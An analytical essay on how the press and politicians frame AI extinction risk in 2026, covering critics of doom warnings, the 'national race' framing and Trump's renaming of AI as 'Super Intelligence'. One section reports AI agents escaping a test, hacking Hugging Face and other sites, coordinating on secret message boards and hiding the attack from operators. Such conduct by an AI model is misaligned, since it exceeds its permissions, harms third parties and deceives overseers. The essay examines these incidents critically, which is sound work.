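His own limited evidence points the other way. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first hear of the danger, they tend to say that perhaps nobody should build such a thing. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years. These are second-hand reports of a few conversations, and people who despair may change the subject instead of saying so. The legislators who proposed bans in 2026 had evidently not given up, but they have powers that most newspaper readers lack.

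Some on the other side are fatalistic too. In Yudkowsky's account, some researchers keep building because others would build anyway, which means they have already accepted that nobody can stop. A public warning is partly an attempt to show them they are wrong, and to succeed it has to include something people can do. Joy listed treaties, inspections, an oath for engineers and whistleblowing, and said he remained optimistic. The alien story, as the Independent printed it, ends with a call for readers to ask themselves what they can do to improve the odds, but it doesn't include an answer.

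A few words can make the difference. In the autumn of 2026, TIME published two headlines ten days apart, Miotti's ending with "While We Still Can" and Irving's with "Until It's Too Late".

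## The case that extinction warnings mislead the public

Columnists who object to these warnings tend to make three claims together: AI cannot wipe out humanity, AI companies promote the warnings out of self-interest, and the warnings distract from the damage AI already does. Each claim can be true while the others are false. For example, a company can profit from an accurate warning, and readers can worry about an imaginary danger without worrying any less about a real one.

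The dispute was already active in 2023 and intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

### Can anyone build superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argued that nobody knows how to create a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible. Today's leading systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Newport thinks that making them bigger will not be nearly enough, because many important inventions are still missing. The companies reply that their models will make these inventions by programming better versions of themselves. Newport sees this as only Good's 1960s idea of an intelligence explosion, which he says lets people discuss science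 fiction in a somber tone and skip the engineering.

The argument reasonably puts the burden of proof on people who predict that a machine will kill billions within a few years. They should be able to explain how anyone will build it, and "it will build itself" is a weak explanation.

Ten weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted it. In September, an OpenAI system had solved another famous problem, about the equations of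 fluid flow, in 88 hours.

These proofs weaken one part of Newport's argument, where he treats nobody knowing how to do something as a reason to think it is far away. At the start of November, nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis either. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

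They are stronger evidence against an older version of the argument. In the 2023 Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued that language models produce fluent text without understanding it and cannot reason, much like "enormous Magic 8 Balls". They added that nobody could test OpenAI's claim that its systems solve problems absent from their training data, because the company kept the data secret. That complaint was fair at the time, but no training data can have contained a proof that nobody had found, and anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof Alpöge released.

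The proofs' implications for superintelligence are less clear. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compared the event to a private company announcing that it had enriched a huge amount of uranium to 15 percent, which is too weak for a bomb, though the same process might enrich it further. He thereby concedes that a machine that proves theorems is not yet deadly. Whether the comparison holds also depends on how much of the world resembles mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

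The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics closely enough for AI to make similar progress in it. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, a week before the Riemann proof, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. (He calls this superintelligence, though the usual definition requires AI to be far better than the best experts.) In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he changed his mind mostly because of the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 the leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, and a year later they were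 solving problems that professionals had failed to solve for decades.

Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less than it seems. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they may value a new concept more than a hundred proofs. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change to its methods makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can measure both. A system that is good only at solving well-defined problems should therefore be more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians. There are signs that it already is. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as it had been a year before.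 METR thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably explained most of the increase.

One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because a system can learn to score well on a poor one without getting smarter. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel proposed measures that would be hard to cheat, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also conceded that AI is currently worse than people at almost everything. He wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor".

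Later that month Patel hosted two researchers who disagreed about when AI would surpass every human expert. Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that it would happen before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil was the more skeptical of the two, and his middle estimate for the automation of all work was 2040. Yet even a 20 percent chance within about two years is too high for the prospect to be called a fairy tale. Newport asserts in his essay that language models will stall. He may still be right, but most of the evidence since September is against him.

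The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds such denials exasperating. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues used to say they would worry when AI agents escaped from their enclosures and conspired to hack websites, or when AI solved the great open problems of mathematics. By September 2026 both had happened. Aaronson accuses skeptics of changing their criteria each time AI meets them. This is a good reply to anyone who set those criteria in advance, though people can also choose the wrong criteria. Some once expected that a computer able to beat the world chess champion would have general intelligence, but the one that did it in 1997 could only play chess.

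An AI's skill at mathematics also doesn't show how hard it would be to control. The strongest theorem prover in the world might be as easy to switch off as a calculator. Newport still thinks the public should fear AI companies, because their belief in superintelligence makes them reckless. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and wants outsiders to intervene.

### Does the story serve the companies?

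In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the British science writer Philip Ball argued that the AI industry has been able to set the terms of the debate because it could draw on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and because politicians and journalists are poor at questioning technologists. He says Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and he thinks the engineers have come to believe it themselves. Once people believe this myth, an engineer who calls his own invention dangerous only seems more brilliant.

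Others put the commercial motive more bluntly. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), read insiders' warnings as a claim that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) made a similar point in Fortune, in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. The warnings might also benefit companies through the law. The Common Dreams opinion article *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the fear a distraction that helps companies get favorable regulation. The technology writer Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, expects "protectionist new AI laws" in 2027.

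A speaker's profit motive has no bearing on whether the danger is real, just as burglars exist even though locksmiths profit from the fear of them. The motive does matter when people have only the speaker's word to go on, as most do when they hear an executive on television.

The history also counts against the line under Ball's headline, which an editor may have written. It calls extinction by AI a story that the industry itself imposed. Yet Ball names Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who told it years ago, and neither ran an AI company. Wiener was warning about machines that escape control in 1960, before there was an AI industry, so the companies may have amplified the story but did not invent it.

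If fear works as a sales pitch for AI companies, investors should respond well to it. Alberto Garzón (2026), in *Have we lost control over AI?*, pointed out that AI companies' share prices had risen spectacularly through years of talk about doom. But AI also became far more capable in those years, which would attract investors with or without the talk. In September 2026, when the talk was at its loudest, AI shares fell for several days, as Natasha Lennard (2026) acknowledged in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Other news may have moved the market that week. Neither price movement is strong evidence, though the fall is the opposite of what we would expect if fear attracted investors.

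Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is also hard to explain if the warnings are a cynical sales pitch. He refused to promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.) Bode replies that Coxon had made a small fortune before he spoke up. In any case, such sacrifices count only against the cynical version of the argument. Ball, Garzón and Newport all grant that the engineers mean what they say, and a sincere belief can still be good for business.

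The companies' positions on legislation are more informative, but also more confusing. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive AI models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though they should have welcomed it if they were spreading fear to get rules that only rich firms can follow. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, while Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported the bill. The governor vetoed it. A critic could answer that OpenAI wanted a weaker law, or a federal one, and that raising vague alarm while opposing particular bills is itself a strategy. The critic may be right, but if the hypothesis fits both support for a law and opposition to it, the companies' positions on bills can't be used to test it.

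Executives' calls for a slowdown raise the same difficulty. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk all urged one in September 2026. If they meant it, this would be an odd way to sell their products. But Bode wrote ten days after Lennard's article that nobody was slowing down, and if so, the calls had required no sacrifice from the companies.

A possible downside of the warnings emerged on November 12, when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco and asked a judge to stop them from developing or releasing new models. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair competition and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their own property, such as computer systems.

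Much of their evidence comes from the executives. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world" but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. It also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". The plaintiffs do not dispute the warnings, and write "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong" near the start of the complaint, before they quote any of the executives.

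Warnings that opponents can quote in court as a confession make poor advertising. However, the lawsuit came after the warnings, so it cannot show what the executives expected to gain from them. The dates of the quotations are better evidence of that. Musk made his comparison in 2014 and Altman made his remark in 2015, when neither man had a language model to sell.

The plaintiffs also cite the papers Anthropic issued two days before the lawsuit for its sale of shares to the public. In them, the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies fill such documents with risks because investors can sue over a danger they were not told about, so careful lawyers probably wrote the warning. That makes it weak evidence that Anthropic was using fear to sell shares, even though the readers were deciding whether to buy them, and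 not much better evidence that the company was afraid.

### Who is to blame when an AI breaks in?

Ball's strongest argument in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) is that readers who picture a rogue machine are less likely to ask what the company behind it did wrong. In late July 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Many reporters wrote that the AI had "gone rogue". Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. The operators could have stopped the agents at any time if they had been watching.

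In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, David Futrelle (2026) described the same summer to the opposite effect. He wrote that when you see one cockroach, you probably have an infestation. After OpenAI's report, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed one case. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had also hit a German wiki and RubyGems, a store of code that programmers across the industry rely on. Investigators found that some 1,200 agents had taken part in the original attack. The agents had planned it, and then tried to cover it up, on secret message boards they had built for themselves. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

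The nonprofits' complaint has at least four versions, which all open with the same break-in and differ mainly over the cause and the remedy.

| Writer | What went wrong | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futrelle | Agents escaped control again and again | AI that companies cannot contain | Aggressive regulation |
| Newport | A reckless experiment | The companies' obsession with superintelligence | Intervention to make the companies follow ordinary safety rules |
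| Ball | Poor security, then poor reporting | Choices made by OpenAI | Laws against present dangers such as fraud and deepfakes |
| The four nonprofits | The first of many attacks, with worse to come | Companies that build what they cannot control | A court order against new models |

Futrelle's list is a strong answer to anyone who thinks loss of control happens only in films. One escape could be a blunder, but several companies had escapes within weeks, in systems their own engineers had built and tested. The list is a weaker answer to Newport and Ball. Both accept that the attacks happened, and we would also expect a run of incidents if several companies were careless in the same way. Futrelle himself writes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. Cotra's "more than 50%" describes how the incident felt to an expert, and other experts have no scale to check it against.

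Mitchell's point is also limited, because an off switch is of little use to people who do not know they need it. According to the nonprofits, OpenAI noticed the attack only days later. The operators were negligent, but their negligence was more dangerous because the agents hid their plans, which makes an attack harder to notice.

Garzón goes further than Ball and claims that people program all of an AI's objectives in advance, which would make blame simple. But by Ball's account, the agents attacked Hugging Face in defiance of their instructions. Engineers train these systems rather than writing out their aims line by line, and that is much of what worries the people who give the warnings. The company is still responsible, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite because he was supposed to control an animal with a mind of its own.

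For the same reason, fear of extinction need not lead people to excuse the companies. The nonprofits accept nearly everything the executives say about the danger and conclude that "Defendants must be stopped."

### Does talk of extinction displace present harms?

In June 2023, shortly after the 22-word statement, the journal Nature published an editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors thought serious discussion of "actual risks" was constructive. Price and Connelly objected that the editors had not considered what would happen if they were wrong. The editorial's advice also depends on the assumption that time spent on one danger is taken from the other, which researchers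 call the distraction hypothesis.

Hanna and Bender made the most substantial version of this case. Their article in Scientific American describes harms that were already happening: wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by management software, and the traumatic work of contractors who label violent material so that chatbots can avoid it. The proofs of 2026 do not weaken this part of the article, because a system that can reason can still help the police arrest the wrong person. Hanna and Bender also proposed a mechanism in which corporate laboratories publish alarming research that outsiders cannot reproduce, people who fear extinction cite it, and regulators then turn their attention to imaginary scenarios. The print edition ran the article under a blunter headline, "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

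Their example was the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they called toothless. The commitments carried no penalties, but they still addressed present harms, since they covered watermarks for AI-generated material and research on bias and privacy.

Lennard argued in The Intercept that, whether or not the executives are sincere, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to sidestep known harms, and that it arrived just as Americans of all parties were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. Bender had made the same complaint to the BBC in May 2026. She said the companies are saying "look over here" while people ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reprints the remark).

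A convenient excuse does not always work, however, and testing whether this one does requires a more exact claim. One version is that if newspapers had printed fewer extinction stories in a given month, people would have paid more attention to present harms in that month or soon after. The claim must also specify which people, because reporters have limited pages, legislators limited hearings and regulators limited budgets, but it is less clear that readers have a limited amount of worry. Experiments can test the effect on readers, but they cannot show what happens in a legislature.

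Even for newspapers, the share of AI coverage devoted to present harms can be a misleading measure of distraction. Suppose a paper prints 100 articles about AI a month, 40 of them about present harms. Then a researcher resigns with a warning, and the paper adds 50 articles about extinction. The share devoted to present harms falls from 40 percent to about 27 percent, but readers still get 40 articles about them. If that number drops to 25, something has pushed those articles out. If it rises to 55, the alarm has made editors more interested in AI of every kind. A simple count would also miss distraction if the number stayed at 40 when a scandal about AI in hospitals would otherwise have raised it to 60.

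Lennard wrote within about a week of the alarm, too early to know which of these was happening. The timing she describes as suspicious can be read another way, because opposition to data centers and classroom AI had grown during years when Hinton, Yudkowsky and others were warning of extinction. The warnings cannot have been very effective at suppressing that opposition.

The November 2026 lawsuit provides a little evidence for each side. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the companies' models, which is literal displacement. But organizations that sue under this law must show some kind of loss, and these plaintiffs blame theirs on the models, not the warnings. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), the plaintiffs' own announcement, mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in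 its headline but not extinction. Within two pages, the complaint goes from a false tip that an AI sent to the Philadelphia police to the death of every human being. These groups evidently see the two kinds of danger as supporting each other.

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan had recommended roughly this three years earlier in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), which argued in TIME that people could take the risk of catastrophe seriously and talk about present harms too. They can, and some laws would help with both. A rule that makes companies report break-ins by their agents protects today's victims and gives early warning of worse incidents. Other measures compete for resources. A legislature that hires only one inspector has to choose between testing models for bioweapons knowledge and investigating discrimination by landlords.

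In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that exaggerated accounts of AI's abilities have encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and that people unfamiliar with the technology are then more likely to accept its mistakes. By this argument, extinction warnings would add to present harms instead of hiding them. The charge is plausible against advertising, but a hospital manager who took an extinction warning seriously would presumably be slower to use AI on patients.

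Bode blames reporters more than companies. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he wrote that the press had missed the collapse of American regulators, which he considers much deadlier than any software. Ten days later he added that doomsday stories let news organizations chase clicks without challenging anyone rich or powerful. He mocked the New York Times for treating Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, as a heroic whistleblower. He also complained that no journalist had asked Coxon how he voted.

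Coxon warned about superintelligence that improves itself, and the argument for loss of control doesn't require a machine to be conscious. Bode therefore misses the point when he says that the press told the public software had become conscious and that Coxon fears the same. How Coxon voted also matters little to the argument. Bode's complaint that reporters passed on a frightening claim without asking for the evidence is stronger. Ball noticed the same thing. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he told viewers to think about the OpenAI hack, and Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether he had anything more to support the claim. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was repeated around the world that week, and as far as Ball could tell, no reporter had asked Hubinger how he worked it out.

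## The case for presenting AI as progress and a national race

Newport objects to extinction warnings because he doubts that anyone knows how to build superintelligence. Other objectors expect AI to become almost as powerful as Yudkowsky does, and want it sooner. They believe it will cure diseases, make people richer and protect the countries that have it, so they fear delay, or a rival developing it first. President Donald Trump has long taken this view, and in September 2026 he changed the government's name for the technology to match.

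### Lives lost to delay

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the optimistic case for AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He called AI a "universal problem solver", a phrase that Jason Blazakis quotes in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and that a death is a form of murder if AI could have prevented it but people stopped others from building that AI. Blazakis groups another investor, Peter Thiel, with Andreessen, though he describes Thiel as having more reservations. Thiel thinks technology has been stagnating for decades and that AI could get it moving again.

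About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, postponing it by a year would result in six million deaths it could have prevented. But if engineers used that year to lower the chance of human extinction from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, they would save eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Even that small gain in safety would justify the wait, but without any gain the six million would die for nothing. The one-in-ten figure is invented and the extinction estimates are personal judgments, so this calculation cannot settle whether delay is worthwhile. It does suggest that Andreessen needs to show both that delay would lead to deaths, which it probably would, and that the extra time would make AI hardly any safer.

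Patients may not need superintelligence. The government's main program for AI in science, which Trump launched in November 2025, focuses on research tools. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), it combines the national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data into one research system, including a platform on which AI helps run experiments. The kind of ban Miotti wants could allow such a program as long as its systems stayed well below superintelligence. A defender of Andreessen could answer that the diseases that are hardest to treat may require the most capable systems, and nobody can yet say which diseases those are.

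The progress framing implies a policy of funding research and removing rules. The White House took credit for both in 2026. Its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) refers to a 2025 plan to find and remove "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead". The words "America's ability to lead" belong to a different argument, about China.

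### A race with no second place

The order that created the Genesis Mission, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, opens by stating that America is "in a race for global technology dominance". According to The Information, when Trump signed an earlier order on AI, he asked his adviser David Sacks, a venture investor, whether it would take the country to the forefront. "Absolutely," Sacks replied. "We got to win." Blaze Media's *MAGA meets the machine* (2025), an opinion article in the conservative press, made the case to Trump supporters who had suspected that AI was a weapon for their opponents. It warned them that "China is advancing" and told them to "stop sitting out the future".

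Supporters of this framing argue that if the United States stops developing AI and China continues, Americans will face the same dangers with less influence over them. That is a good reason to reject a pause by only one country, but it counts against a treaty only if China would refuse to sign or would cheat.

Trump adds the stronger premise that there will probably be no second place. "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins," he said while talking about a new government website (quoted in Hendrix (2026), *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). Most technologies do not give the first country a permanent lead. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb four years after the United States built the first one. But a small lead in AI might become permanent if it set off Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving itself. That process is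 also the one that frightens people most. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer at Meta, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". The best reason to think that the race has no second place is therefore also a reason to doubt that the winner would control the AI.

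A lead could be useful for safety too. A country nine months ahead of its rival could spend six months testing its systems and still finish first. Trump says America is ahead, but he has argued that any slowdown would squander the lead, which rules out using it for testing.

The claim that a rival will not wait depends partly on what the Chinese government believes. Earlier research found that Chinese official media covered AI mostly positively, as one would expect from a government that wants to develop it quickly. In November 2026, however, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, and a Chinese official might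 be glad if it slowed American companies. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that China sees no danger. The race framing is a reason to build faster, whereas Qiushi presents AI as a problem for global governance, which is a reason to hold talks on common rules. American officials could use those talks to find out whether the Chinese fear is sincere.

American officials have not followed the race framing consistently either. In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets both as a more cautious, custodial approach, though their stated aims also included speeding up the use of advanced AI. According to The Information, Trump's agenda ran into trouble partly because powerful new models such as Anthropic's Mythos had made bankers and intelligence agencies fear a computer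 security disaster, and because public opinion had turned against AI over jobs and electricity prices.

### "I am the Hoax Buster"

When Coxon's warning brought extinction into the news that September, Trump said his priority was to stay ahead of China (Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026)). On September 14 he went further on his social network, Truth Social, where he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", according to the Agence France-Presse report in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's onstage interview in Los Angeles and told the audience that "the robots will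 not be taking over".

Basu (2026) observed in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had turned a complicated debate into the kind of story he has told for a decade, with a hoax, a conspiracy and one man at the center. Some of his allies were already telling a similar story. Sacks blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. Trump also asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. The question is awkward for columnists who think fear sells AI. They suspect a trick, as Trump does, but they disagree with him about whether the executives gain from it.

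Trump made this case most fully in a September 21 post, which Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) quotes at length. He claimed that the people now warning about AI once said "We'll all be dead in twelve years" because of global warming. He wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and refused to stifle something that would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

Trump's comparison with climate change is a poor argument. He named nobody who had made both predictions, and the best-known warnings about AI come from computer scientists such as Hinton and Bengio. Raw Story pointed out that NASA, under Trump's administration, rejects his claim that the planet was cooling. Someone can consistently believe that AI will transform the economy and will not rebel. The steam engine transformed the economy without posing that danger, but Trump gave no reason to expect the same of machines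 that can plan.

His post did propose a remedy. He wrote "We will be careful" and promised that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". His administration has since created a Super Intelligence Task Force, which has issued guidance on compliance. Police and prosecutors mostly act after somebody has done harm. That is sensible for fraud or a break-in by an AI agent, but it can't protect against a failure so severe that no prosecutors are left to respond.

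### From "artificial" to "super"

Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's explanation that Trump wanted to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. The timing fits that explanation, but he had disliked the old name for some time. Hendrix recalls that in July 2025 Trump said he did not like "anything that's artificial" and called AI "pure genius". That December he tried out "supreme intelligence". On September 19, 2026, he opened an online poll of alternatives that included "Extreme Intelligence". Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would write "Super Intelligence" in all its documents, and he hoped the rest of the world would follow.

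He signed the order on September 29, hours after nearly two dozen technology leaders discussed the risks of AI at a White House lunch, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The official version, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs the executive branch, as far as the law allows, to replace the old terms with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and states that it "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. According to Giella, this covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else that is not a statute.

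The order's stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when they first used the term "artificial intelligence". This is historically doubtful, because John McCarthy proposed the term to a group of scientists at Dartmouth College in the 1950s, the same decade in which Turing gave a radio talk about machines that might outthink people.

The order defines the new term by using the existing legal definition of the old one. That definition covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition.

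The order doesn't require newspapers to use the new name, so Trump turned to insults. On October 8 he wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the term "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" Many of his supporters disliked the post, according to Raw Story's *'What has happened to you?'* (2026). On October 27 he attacked the Wall Street Journal for keeping the old name. A month later he criticized Fox News host Shannon Bream and claimed that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, would soon make the new term mandatory.

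Bream kept saying "AI" on her program the next day. Whatever people call it, she told a Republican senator, "the questions are still the same." Her colleague Brit Hume replied that no government agency can force people to use a name. Newsroom America's *Poynter reports Trump push to rename AI* (2026) summarizes the exchange from an account by Poynter, an American institute for journalists.

People who depend on the president have been more cooperative. Elon Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit SpaceXSI, and Mark Zuckerberg used the new term when he presented Meta's quarterly results. Federal agencies have mostly complied, though when the Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence", half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

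Many headline writers put the new name in quotation marks, which let them report it without adopting it. The Fox Business article *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) did this in its headline, but later mentioned a "separate SI accord" as though readers already used the abbreviation.

### What the new name does

The table applies Entman's four functions to the renaming and to the two older framings behind it.

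| Function | Progress | National race | The renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Disease and stagnation that AI could end sooner | America could lose its lead | A name that undersells the technology |
| Cause | Rules and pessimism | A rival that will not wait, and Americans who want to slow down | A term from the 1950s, and people who still use it |
| Moral judgment | Delay kills | Slowing down squanders American success | Users of the old term are "the enemy" |
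| Remedy | Fund research and remove rules | Build faster and leave companies mostly alone | Say "Super Intelligence" |

The order itself contains only part of the last column. It praises the "limitless opportunities" that the technology creates but blames nobody. The first mention of enemies came nine days later, in the October post. The order's remedy also concerns only wording, so it would be compatible with strict regulation of Super Intelligence. The policy on regulation came from the events around the order. At the same White House gathering, technology executives signed an accord to regulate themselves, which Trump praised as "morally binding", and Vice President JD Vance spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

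Because the order keeps the legal definition, it comes closer than most political language to Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment, in which only the wording changed. But "super" implies something about ability that "artificial" does not. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the word more aspirational than accurate.

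People who fear extinction also use the word "superintelligence" for what they fear. Blazakis, who has given such warnings himself, writes that it suggests abundance to one school and doom to the other. Miotti and Senator Sanders want to ban superintelligence by name. Someone who has read their articles and then learns that the government is inaugurating an era of Super Intelligence could reasonably conclude that the dangerous machine has arrived. The name also weakens Newport's more reassuring argument that superintelligence is a fairy tale.

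On November 13, 2026, a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the United States, and a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, whether AI might be involved. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin said, adding that he could not rule anything out. Calling it SI, for Super Intelligence, made a possible software fault sound like the act of a superintelligence. Even Trump has noticed the problem, saying on December 4 that the technology was indeed super, but "sometimes it might be too super", and that people had to be a little careful.

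The ambiguity could also help opponents of a ban. A law against Super Intelligence would forbid spam filters if it used the order's vocabulary, which makes the proposal sound absurd. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has promised that Congress will not adopt this vocabulary. He would reserve "SI" for advanced language models that have reached, or nearly reached, the standard the words imply. That would preserve the distinction between such models and tools like spam filters, which both sides need to debate a ban.

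The evidence so far covers who uses the name "Super Intelligence" (SI), but not how it affects people who hear it. MIT Technology Review found uneven adoption and concern that the term had become a test of political loyalty, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026). If so, listeners may learn more from "SI" about the speaker's politics than about the machine, and the name may change opinion about AI very little. Hugh Linehan, a columnist at the Irish Times, expects the name to fail. According to the subheading of his *Donald Trump's rebranding of AI is doomed from the start* (2026), rebranding campaigns always come second to how people choose to speak.

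A survey experiment could test the effect cheaply. Researchers would give two randomly assigned groups the same news story, with "artificial intelligence" in one version and "Super Intelligence" in the other, and ask both groups how much regulation they want. If Trump's theory is right, the second group would want less. But people who warn about AI's dangers also use the word "superintelligence," which is some reason to expect that group to want more.

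## Whose warning should count, and how certain it must be

Most newspaper readers can't check an argument about extinction themselves, so they have to judge the person making it. Two critics of the coverage think reporters have been choosing their experts badly. Ball complained in Prospect that hardly anyone had asked where the warnings of September 2026 came from, because reporters assumed that the people who make the technology know best. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who had objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to the subheading of an article Ball had written for the New World three weeks earlier, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators.

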